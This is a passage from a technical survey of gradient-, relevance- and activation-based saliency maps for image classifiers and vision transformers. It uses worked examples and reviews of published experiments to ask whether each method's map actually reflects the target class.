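A negative signal at an open ReLU means that more activity in that unit would lower the target's logit. The true gradient keeps this evidence against the class, but the other two methods set it to zero.

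LRP redistributes the logit from layer to layer, and a unit's relevance is its share. The z-plus rule makes the division with positive weights only. If $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $w_{ij}^+$ the same weight with negative values set to zero, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

The rule needs no test at the ReLU, because a unit with a closed ReLU has $x_i = 0$ and receives nothing. Other versions of LRP do use the negative weights. One of them, LRP-z, uses all weights with their signs and gives the same result as gradient times input in a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

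In the three-location network, the rules give the following values for the target "cat", summed over the three inputs at each location.

| Rule | Cat | Dog | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 10/9 | 5/9 | 0 |

With the true gradient, the cat's mark is four times the dog's. Guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule reduce the ratio to two because they discard the muzzle's −1/3. DeconvNet loses the most class signal. It sends the same signal through closed and open ReLUs, so its map is uniform whether the target is "cat" or "dog". This network has only one layer of ReLUs, and deeper networks lose more of the class signal.

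### Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet as image reconstruction

Nie and colleagues prove their main result for a network with one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. All the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero. In such a network, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever logit it starts from. To prove this, they analyze one patch of the image at a time.

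1. The weight from each filter to the chosen logit is random. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights, so all the others count positively.
2. The forward ReLU drops the filters that did not respond to the patch. Those that remain all resemble the patch to some degree.
3. In an average over many such filters, their differences cancel and a copy of the patch remains.
4. The copies together make up the image. Another logit has other random weights, but their average is the same.

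The plain gradient keeps the negative weights in the first step, so the filters cancel and the map is random noise. DeconvNet also gives noise, because it includes filters that did not respond to the patch, but with max-pooling it behaves like guided backpropagation. The cell with the largest response in a pooling region usually has a positive response, so sending the signal only to that cell has nearly the same effect as checking the forward ReLU. The match is never perfect, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

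The result also depends on the filters being small, because the number needed for a good copy of the image grows with filter size. In networks with random weights and no convolution, where each hidden unit connects to every pixel, guided backpropagation produced noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units, the picture was poorer than that from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Trained weights are not independent random draws, so the theorem does not cover the trained VGG-16. Nie and colleagues argue that this network's convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and that the remaining picture is nearly the same for every unit in the first fully connected layer. The class weights then only mix near-copies of one picture. To support the claim that the pictures are nearly the same, they show that two randomly chosen units in that layer have very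 similar histograms of weights. This is weak evidence, because two units can have the same weights in a different order and respond to different things.

The experiments by Nie and colleagues are better evidence. On a photograph of a tabby cat, the guided and DeconvNet maps from the trained VGG-16 barely changed when the target was a randomly chosen class, while the plain gradient changed greatly. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the average distance between the maps for two random classes on the same image was much larger for the plain gradient than for either modified method. When they replaced the trained fully connected layers of VGG-16 with random ones, the guided map looked almost the same. Those layers contain all the class-specific weights, so the guided map was not showing the class.

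The same measurements are less informative about the plain gradient, because two maps of noise can be far apart without either one marking an object. The average distance was large even in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the plain gradient's maps are noise.

### Why non-negative weights erase the target

The z-plus rule fails for a different reason, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain in *When Explanations Lie*. For a given image, the shares in each layer form a matrix, and the backward pass multiplies the starting signal by these matrices in turn. Under the z-plus rule, these matrices have no negative entries.

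Suppose every layer has the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the starting signals are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Dividing the matrix by 3 would make its columns add up to one, as the z-plus rule requires, but would only change the scale. The cosine similarity in the table is 1 when two signals point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

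| Layers | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The signal for "cat" is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and the signal for "dog" is half of (1, 1) minus half of (1, −1). Each layer triples the common part, (1, 1), and leaves the difference, (1, −1), unchanged. After three layers the common part is 27 times as large as the difference, so a heat map rescaled for display shows almost only the common part.

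If the off-diagonal entries are −1, each layer triples the difference and leaves the common part unchanged. After three layers the signals are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), with a cosine similarity of −0.997. The signs now separate the classes clearly, but a map that drops them shows (14, 13) and (13, 14), which look as alike as before.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix if the sequence converges to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class affects only the multiple, and rescaling the map removes that difference. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. In convolutional layers, the signals converge more slowly across the image because each filter mixes only neighbouring locations. The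 last feature maps in ResNet-50 have only 7 × 7 cells, so a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix most of the grid.

Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes. Using 200 images for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, they replaced the signal at a late layer with two random vectors, sent both back through the network, and computed their cosine similarity at each layer. All the modified methods they tested except DeepLIFT and LRP-z reached a similarity of at least 0.99, though one version of LRP with large negative terms converged less strongly on VGG-16. For the z-plus rule, the median similarity in the six-layer network was above 0.999999.

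Sixt and colleagues also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also converged in these measurements, but the theorem does not cover them because they apply a ReLU to the backward signal itself, so their backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. For these two methods, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

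The plain gradient keeps the class signal, as do integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which average gradients. Grad-CAM also keeps it because it stops at the last convolutional layer. DeepLIFT, which sends back differences between the image's activations and those of a reference image, treats positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's signals also converged to a single line. Negative entries alone do not prevent this convergence, since the matrix with −1 off the diagonal also pushes every signal onto a single line. The true gradient does not converge this way in practice, probably because the mixture of signs differs from layer to layer.

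A common remedy is to use LRP-z in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the target then changes how strongly the map marks each region, but not the fine detail within it. Selvaraju and colleagues' Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, probably has the same weakness. They point to the stripes in its "tiger cat" map as features important for that class. However, Grad-CAM supplies only the region, and the stripes come from guided backpropagation, which would also draw them for "boxer". The map is therefore not evidence that the stripes matter to the classifier, although they may well matter.

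Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for how guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule behave. Both methods discard negative terms, and Zheng and colleagues prove that in a wide random network with one hidden layer this brings the map close to the input. The proof assumes that the weights have no preferred direction, but they need not be Gaussian. Zheng and colleagues also object to the account by Sixt and colleagues, which implies that no change to the top layers should affect the map. When they set most of the top layers' weights to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. The two findings may not seriously conflict, since convergence across the image is slow in convolutional layers and a signal that starts from only a few places can leave other regions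 dark.

### One picture for every class

Maps of real photographs agree with this analysis. Gu and colleagues used the z-plus rule to produce LRP maps for an image's top classes and for ten random classes, and judged by eye that the maps were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues measured the difference between a similar pair, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". With each map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the total difference was 0.000371.

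Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity between maps for different classes to the ReLUs and pooling choices that all classes share. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and the plain gradient is evidence for their view, because it passes through the same open ReLUs without converging. The shared ReLUs and pooling choices limit which pixels a map can mark, but the values on those pixels become alike across classes because negative terms are lost.

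In an earlier experiment, though, the plain gradient barely changed with the starting point of the backward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), compared it with DeconvNet and with a combination that has the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the resulting ReLU states and pooling choices fixed, and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from a random unit, and from a random positive mixture of all units in the layer. For all three methods, these starting points gave pictures that barely differed, especially when the starting layer was the one that outputs the class scores.

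Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the plain gradient and the combined method mark whatever foreground object the network has detected, and that choosing another class does not select another object. They used this to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet images, starting from the highest-scoring class and refining the map with a segmentation algorithm. The overlap with the true outline averaged 57% for the plain gradient on AlexNet and 56% for the combined method. DeconvNet reached 48%, hardly more than the 46% for a fixed blob. The network had been trained on only 215 of the 445 object categories, so the maps often found an object whose exact class could not have been the target.

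### Randomising the weights

The random-weight check that the plain gradient passed and guided backpropagation failed comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They randomised the layers of trained networks cumulatively, from the output down. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others trained. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

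Grad-CAM also passed, but Guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The guided maps of these networks still marked plausible parts of the digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

The first randomization step, at the top of the network, replaces only the weights that lead to the class scores and leaves every ReLU unchanged. A map that stays the same after this step cannot depend on those weights, so it cannot depend on the target. For the signed versions of the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several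 more blocks were randomized. The class weights therefore affected the signs strongly and the visible shape much less.

Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the guided maps identical when early layers were random. The corrected maps do change, so guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, but it still ignores the last one. Grad-CAM passed, but not clearly. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed near the top, along with those of guided backpropagation, though this may partly reflect how smooth and coarse its maps are.

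*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. It uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains a separate network to name each. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label and passed the modified check. This is good evidence that guided maps can reflect what a network has learned to look for. But the paper compares two networks with different tasks, not two target classes in one network, so it does not contradict the finding that guided maps ignore the target.

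Another criticism concerns the order of randomisation. As Zheng and colleagues summarise it, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that randomising from the top tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so the units with the largest activations still dominate the map. It also finds that these checks rank methods differently from tests that cover parts of the image. Zheng and colleagues doubt that large activations are the cause, because in the higher layers of VGG-16 they got nearly the same maps from the smallest active units as from the largest. The criticism is a good reason not to treat the check as a general ranking of methods. It does not bear on the narrower question of whether guided backpropagation's maps depend on the class, which can be tested by comparing maps for two targets, without random weights. Surveys have kept the original verdict,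 and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the check.

### Whether the plain gradient has the same fault

Selvaraju and colleagues list the plain gradient with guided backpropagation and DeconvNet and write that such methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes. Gu and colleagues say the same of gradient maps in general. Nie and colleagues disagree about the plain gradient, calling it class-sensitive. They cite Mahendran and Vedaldi, as well as Selvaraju and colleagues, in support, but both papers take the opposite view.

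| Evidence | Modified rules | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues, cat and dog photograph | Guided maps nearly identical | No map shown |
| Gu and colleagues, LRP maps for several classes | Almost identical | Not tested |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, different starting units | Barely differ | Barely differ |
| Nie and colleagues, two random classes on 10,000 images | Small distance | Much larger distance |
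| Sixt and colleagues, correct and random class on 200 images | SSIM very close to 1 | In the group that does not converge, with SSIM of 0.4 to 0.8 |

All the evidence suggests that guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and the z-plus rule produce maps that hardly change with the target class, and so cannot be class-discriminative. There is a plausible mechanism for this in each method.

The claim that maps for different classes are nearly identical is too strong for the plain gradient. Of the three papers supporting this claim, only the one by Mahendran and Vedaldi tests the plain gradient, and its evidence is mostly a visual comparison. The measurements on many images are stronger evidence, and they show that the map changes with the target class.

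Nie and colleagues also say that the plain gradient highlights the pixels that matter to the class, but their tests do not establish this. One test measured the distance between two maps, which grows when the speckle inside an object changes, even if both maps cover the same object. In the other test, they slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed and the guided map did not. However, the alteration changed the states of the ReLUs as well as the target, and the picture still showed only a panda.

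Both sides can be partly right, because the plain gradient's values depend on the target while the region it marks may remain the whole foreground. This would explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little change by eye where Nie and colleagues measured a large one. The plain gradient is class-sensitive, but these experiments don't establish whether it is class-discriminative, because none of them includes its maps for two classes whose objects are both in the photograph.

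## When activation maps mark other classes too

Activation maps avoid two weaknesses of the plain gradient. They do not trace the signal back through the edge filters near the pixels, and they keep the sign of the evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM because its channels respond to parts of objects, while the fully connected layers after it lose spatial information. The class weights set how much each channel contributes to the map, and the final ReLU removes locations where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it.

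Some of the best illustrations come from networks that answer questions about pictures or write captions for them. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a question-answering network and asked the network for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" marks the red lower part, the map for "yellow" marks the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. In a captioning example, the map marks the man and the pizza named in the caption but not a woman nearby. These are selected examples, but each picture contains something that the map could have marked by mistake.

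A class activation map for "cat" can still mark the dog, sometimes because the classifier actually uses the dog as evidence for "cat" and sometimes because of how the map is computed or displayed.

### Channels that respond to both animals

In the three-location network, the class activation map for "cat" is (4, 1, 0). The map also marks the dog because cats and dogs share the fur feature. The final ReLU doesn't remove this mark because it only zeroes negative values, and the total at the dog's location is positive.

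The size of the mark depends on the shared channel's weight for the target class. If fur has weight $w$ for "cat", the map's value is $w + 2$ on the cat and $w - 1$ on the dog. The dog's mark is 25% of the cat's when $w = 2$, 57% when $w = 5$, and 75% when $w = 10$.

The map also depends on the amount of fur. If the dog's fur value were 3 instead of 1, its location would get −1 + 6 = 5, and the map for "cat" would be strongest on the dog. Because CAM splits the logit exactly, this map would correctly show that the dog's location adds more to the small network's "cat" logit than the cat's location does. The map would be faithful but not class-discriminative.

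Negative weights reduce how much an activation map marks other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the effect of losing some of this negative evidence by computing Grad-CAM's weights with the ReLU rule of guided backpropagation. The maps for "tiger cat" became less class-discriminative, although the localisation error on ImageNet fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%. With DeconvNet's rule, the error rose to 83.95%. An activation map can therefore lose part of its class signal in the few layers between the logit and the feature maps.

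Combining several activation maps does not necessarily remove marks on other classes. *Fusion-CAM* merges a Grad-CAM map with one from Score-CAM, which masks the photograph with each feature map and weights that map by the score the network then gives the target. *Fusion-CAM* claims that the merged map is more robust to class confusion. But where the two maps agree, the merging rule keeps roughly the larger value, so a mark on the dog that appears in both remains. The paper's main measurements track the score of a single class as parts of the image disappear or reappear, so they do not test this claim.

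### Rescaling each map to full brightness

Software usually divides a map by its own maximum before displaying it, so the strongest location always has full brightness. This hides how much evidence there was before scaling.

Suppose the small network has a third class, "car", with weights of 0 for cat parts, 0 for dog parts and 0.1 for fur. The car logit is 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.07, compared with 1.67 for each animal class.

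| Target | CAM | Divided by its own maximum | Divided by the maximum over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1, 0) | (1, 0.25, 0) | (1, 0.25, 0) |
| dog | (1, 4, 0) | (0.25, 1, 0) | (0.25, 1, 0) |
| car | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.025, 0.025, 0) |

When each map has its own scale, the map for "car" marks both animals as brightly as the other maps mark their targets, but on a common scale it is almost black. Activation maps also leave out the constant that most classifiers add to each logit. If that constant were −10 for "car", the logit would be about −9.9 and the map would look the same.

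Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) met a similar problem in *CAManim* when they drew activation maps for every layer of a network. When the map from an early block of DenseNet-161 is scaled by its own smallest and largest values, it shows a clear response to small patterns. On a scale common to all layers, the same map is much fainter. They compared layers, not classes, but a common scale should be just as useful for two targets on one photograph. The maximum of the unscaled map is also informative. In one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues rejected a class as absent if the maximum of its map fell below a threshold. They could not have done this if each map had first been scaled to a maximum of 1.

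Thresholds relative to the maximum have the opposite problem, because they can make a weak mark count as much as a strong one. To draw boxes on ImageNet photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of each map's maximum. The dog's mark in the map for "cat" is 25% of the maximum, so this threshold would include the dog as part of the cat.

### Averaging the gradient over locations

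Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradient over all locations. Averaging loses information when the same feature raises the class score in one place and lowers it in another.

If one channel has activations (1, 1) at two locations and gradients (3, −1), its average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM marks both locations equally. If the score is linear in these activations, it is 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2, and setting the second activation to zero would raise it to 3, so Grad-CAM marks a location that lowers the score. With activations (1, 3) and the same gradients, it would mark the second location three times as strongly as the first, which supports the class.

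Draelos and Carin (2020), in *HiResCAM*, leave out the average. Their method multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives (3, −1), which is each location's contribution. The formula becomes gradient times input when it is applied to the input image instead of a late layer.

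Draelos and Carin prove that the map is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The logit is then a weighted sum with a separate weight for each channel and location,

$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^c_{k,ij}\, A^k_{ij} + b_c$$

and the gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. Each value of the HiResCAM map is therefore the cell's contribution, and the values add up to the logit minus its constant. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so the proof does not cover it. In such a network, HiResCAM multiplies activations by local sensitivities, with the limits that gradient times input has at the pixels.

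HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree when each channel's gradient is the same at every position, because averaging then changes nothing. This holds at the last convolutional layer of networks with CAM's head, such as the usual ResNets. The criticism of Grad-CAM applies mainly to networks with fully connected layers, including the VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and to maps from earlier layers.

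On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM can mark areas outside the lungs when the target is a lung finding. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices through the body, and radiologists look for many abnormalities in the same scan. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) trained a network called AxialNet on a dataset of 36,316 scans to recognise 80 kinds of finding. AxialNet scores each slice with one fully connected layer and averages the scores, so HiResCAM's guarantee still holds. For three lung findings (groundglass, opacity and aspiration), the paper shows examples in which Grad-CAM marks the heart or the body wall while HiResCAM marks the lung. For three other findings, both methods gave reasonable maps.

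Draelos and Carin suspect, but did not test, that the cause is a feature the heart shares with these lung findings. The findings look light grey on a scan, and the heart is a lighter grey than the lung tissue next to it, so a channel that detects light grey would respond most strongly at the heart. AxialNet can learn a separate weight for each position, which lets it count light grey in the lungs and ignore it at the heart. Grad-CAM's average discards these differences between positions.

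The measurements are less clear than the pictures. Draelos and Carin measured the share of a map's marked values that lies in organs where the finding can occur, a score called OrganIoU. They also trained a second version of AxialNet with a penalty for HiResCAM values outside those organs.

| OrganIoU (maximum 100) | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all findings | 20.1 | 20.7 |
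| Ordinary training, focal findings such as nodules | 22.6 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary training, diffuse findings such as emphysema | 17.3 | 21.4 |
| Training with the penalty, all findings | 21.4 | 27.6 |

With ordinary training, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM score nearly the same, and Grad-CAM is ahead on focal findings. The large gap appears only after training that directly improved HiResCAM's maps. However, those maps show exactly which locations AxialNet uses, so the rise from 20.7 to 27.6 means the network came to rely more on the right organs, a change that Grad-CAM's maps showed only slightly.

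The 2020 paper treats OrganIoU as a measure of how good an explanation is, while the 2021 paper treats it as a measure of the network and argues that experiments cannot establish whether an explanation method is accurate. The later view of the score is more convincing. In one patient, the ordinary AxialNet seems to have predicted hardening of the great vessels partly from fat in the body wall, and a faithful map gets a lower score for marking that fat.

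Draelos and Carin trained VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines for 20 kinds of object, and measured how well each map overlapped the outline. Grad-CAM did better, with an average score of 33.3 against 28.5 for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that some features, such as fur for animals, go with particular classes, so spreading a channel's weight over the image fills in more of the object. This makes Grad-CAM useful for finding outlines, but greater overlap does not show that the classifier used all the marked places. If the picture contains a second furry animal, the same averaging could mark it too.

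In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, and most CAM methods still gave positive values there. They also analysed Grad-CAM mathematically on a simple masked network before training. Grad-CAM can mark unused locations because it averages each channel's gradients over the whole map. If a channel has activations (1, 1) and gradients (2, 0), the second location has no effect on the class score, but Grad-CAM gives both locations a value of 1. HiResCAM multiplies activations and gradients at each location, which gives (2, 0).

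### Cells that see most of the photograph

In the enlarged map, each cell of VGG-16's last convolutional layer covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. But the cell's value can depend on a square 196 pixels wide, in an input only 224 pixels wide. Pixels near the centre of the square usually have more influence, so a cell's position is often a reasonable guide to which pixels affected it most, though the formulas don't guarantee this.

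Suppose the cat-part channel in the small network responds one location too far to the right. It detects the cat's ears but places the response at the dog's location. The CAM for "cat" becomes (2, 3, 0), which is strongest at the dog's location. The logit is still (2 + 3 + 0)/3 = 5/3.

Training does little to prevent this in a network with global average pooling. The head averages each channel over the image, so moving a response to another cell leaves every logit unchanged, and image labels don't include the object's location. HiResCAM gives the same misleading map, up to a constant factor. Its guarantee applies to cells of the feature map, although Draelos and Carin describe the method as showing exactly which parts of the scan contributed most.

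Each cell in a shallower layer responds to a smaller part of the image, but the layer's channels are also less specific to a class. In a 200-layer ResNet, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and more at layers where the grid changes size. The maps separated classes considerably less well in shallower layers. Using a shallower layer therefore gives more precise positions but separates the cat from the dog less well.

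### The photograph that became an airliner

A different problem is that Grad-CAM can mark an object even when the network gives its class almost no probability. In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with near certainty. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still found them. The researchers present this as robustness to adversarial noise.

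They describe the network as completely certain that the animals are absent, but softmax probabilities do not show this, because they depend only on differences between logits. These figures mean that the "airliner" logit was about 46 higher than the "boxer" logit. The "boxer" logit itself may hardly have changed. If the small network had an "airliner" class with a logit of 50, the probability of "cat" would fall to about $10^{-21}$, but the "cat" logit and map would stay exactly the same. The map would then correctly show evidence that is still there.

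Another possibility is that most of the evidence for "boxer" disappeared. If every channel value in the small network fell to a hundredth of its original value, the cat's logit would too, but its map after rescaling would still be (1, 0.25, 0). The paper reports probabilities and rescaled maps, which are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Comparing the logits before and after the change, or the maps on a common scale, could distinguish them.

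The example shows that the last feature maps still contained activity in the right places, and that the class weights could pick it out. This helps someone who wants to find the dog. Explaining the answer would require a map for "airliner", which the figure does not include.

### Maps that take no class as input

Some methods in the same family have no target class. *Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) computes the first principal component of the last convolutional layer's feature maps. This component is the set of channel weights, of fixed total size, that gives the strongest overall response across the image. The map is the sum of the feature maps multiplied by these weights. The calculation uses no class weights or gradients.

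In the small network, the channels for cat parts, dog parts and fur have values (1, 0, 1) at the cat, (0, 1, 1) at the dog and zeros at the background. The first principal component weights these channels in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2, so the map over cat, dog and background is proportional to (3, 3, 0). It marks both animals equally, mostly because of their fur. The second component uses the ratio 1 : −1 : 0 and gives (1, −1, 0). This map separates the animals, but its sign is arbitrary, so it doesn't show which of them supports "cat". Muhammad and Yeasin also show pictures in which the first two components mark different objects.

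Muhammad and Yeasin report a localisation error of 47.67% for Eigen-CAM on VGG-16, compared with 56.51% for Grad-CAM, but the two figures measure different things. VGG-16 misclassifies 30.38% of the images, and each of these counts as an error for Grad-CAM, however accurate its box is. Eigen-CAM needs no class, so its boxes are scored on all the images regardless of the predicted class. Grad-CAM's box was right on about 62% of the images that VGG-16 classified correctly, whereas Eigen-CAM's was right on 52% of all images. Objects may be easier to locate in correctly classified images, so this does not prove that Grad-CAM is better, but the published comparison does not show that Eigen-CAM is better either.

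Muhammad and Yeasin consider it an advantage that Eigen-CAM's map doesn't depend on the class, because the map still marks an object when the classifier is wrong. In one of their examples, VGG-16 gives "dogsled" a probability of 0.543 and "collie" 0.133, and Eigen-CAM marks the collie. The map shows that the network has detected something there, but it cannot show why the network gave "dogsled" the highest probability.

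The Eigen-CAM paper also reports on photographs altered to change VGG-16's answer. In its two examples, Eigen-CAM's map barely changed while Grad-CAM's did. If the target followed the new prediction, as is usual, Grad-CAM's map ought to change. In the airliner example, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the animals as targets, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Kaczmarek and colleagues rightly describe Eigen-CAM as non-discriminative. Despite its name, it belongs with maps of what a network detects rather than with class activation maps.

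### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Every layer updates each token with information from the others, according to a table of attention weights. Many of these networks also have an extra class token, from which the last layer computes the logits.

Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), combines the tables of all layers into one map. A layer has several tables, one for each of its parallel attention heads. Let $A^{(l)}$ be their average in layer $l$, and $I$ the identity matrix, which stands for the information that a token keeps from the layer before. The method computes

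$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right)$$

The class token's row of $R$ gives one value per patch. The attention weights are fixed once the photograph has passed through the network, and the formula contains no logit, so the map is the same for "cat", "dog" and every other class, as it is with Eigen-CAM. The map also leaves out what the tokens contain, and a patch can receive a lot of attention while supplying evidence against the class.

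Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, make the map depend on the target class. They propagate relevance from the target's logit back through the network with a form of LRP. At each layer, they multiply the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the target's logit with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. They then combine the layers by matrix multiplication, much as rollout does. On pictures with objects of two classes, their maps changed with the target.

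Setting negative products to zero discards evidence against the target, as the z-plus rule does. But with the z-plus rule, only the starting signal differs between classes, and every later matrix is the same. Here the target's gradient enters at each layer, so the matrices differ too, which probably explains why the maps remain specific to the class. Features that support both animals can still cause both to be marked. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the calculation by using the positive part of the gradient with respect to the attention weights as the map and combining it over layers. This method still depends on the target and discards evidence against it.

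### Image-text models

CLIP and similar models have no fixed list of classes. They turn a photograph into one vector and a text, such as "a photo of a cat", into another, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. The similarity between the two vectors serves as the logit. A map made by comparing the text vector with the output token of each patch often marks the background or other unrelated regions.

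One reason is that the model does not itself compare patches with text. In the transformer versions of CLIP, training compares the text only with the class token's vector, so training does not require a patch's output token to match a text about that patch. The patch similarities also do not add up to the image's score, as the cells of a CAM do.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP Surgery*, identify two further causes. First, attention in the later layers mixes information from unrelated regions, so a patch's token may describe something elsewhere in the picture. Li and colleagues replace it with attention that links patches with similar content. Second, the vectors for different texts have much in common, so some marks appear for every text.

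A small example shows the effect of the common part. Suppose the text vectors are (3, 1, 0) for "cat" and (3, 0, 1) for "dog", and the patch vectors are (1, 1, 0) on the cat, (1, 0, 1) on the dog and (2, 0, 0) on the background. The table gives the cosine similarity between each text vector and each patch vector.

| Text | Cat patch | Dog patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
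| dog | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| cat, minus the average of both texts | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0 |

The background scores highest for both texts because it matches the part they share. Subtracting the average removes that part and leaves a map that is positive only on the cat. *CLIP Surgery* uses a weighted version of this subtraction. The result then depends on the other texts on the list, so it no longer describes the similarity to "cat" alone.

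Later work has found other sources of stray marks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that large vision transformers, including a CLIP-type model, reuse some background patches to store information about the whole image. The tokens there have unusually large values and contain little information about their own patch. Adding a few extra tokens during training gave the networks another place to store this information and removed most of the artefacts. *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the noise in CLIP's patch maps to the last layer's residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, and gets cleaner maps by removing it. In both cases, a token's content no longer matches its position, much like the cat-part channel that responds at the dog's location.

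## Tests of whether a map follows the class

The worked examples show that both kinds of map can mark the wrong animal, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Researchers have measured it in several ways, and a method that does well in one test often does badly in another, mostly because the tests measure different properties.

### One property without the others

A map is class-sensitive if it changes with the target, class-discriminative if it marks only the target's object, and faithful if it marks what the score depends on. Papers often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for the others. Three artificial maps of the photograph with the cat and the dog show how a map can have one property and lack another.

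| Map (values at cat, dog, background) | Target "cat" | Target "dog" | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, drawn again for each target | (0.3, 0.5, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) | Class-sensitive |
| Outline of the larger animal, here the cat | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | Class-discriminative for "cat" |
| CAM on a network whose "cat" and "dog" scores use only fur | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | Faithful |

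The outline matches the target "cat" by chance, since it does not depend on the classifier and would look the same for any target. In the last row, the fur of both animals raises both logits equally, so an accurate map must mark both animals whichever class is the target.

If a method gives a class-discriminative map for each of the two animals, it is also class-sensitive, because the two maps mark different places. But it need not be faithful, since a separately trained object detector could draw both outlines without using the classifier.

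### The pointing game

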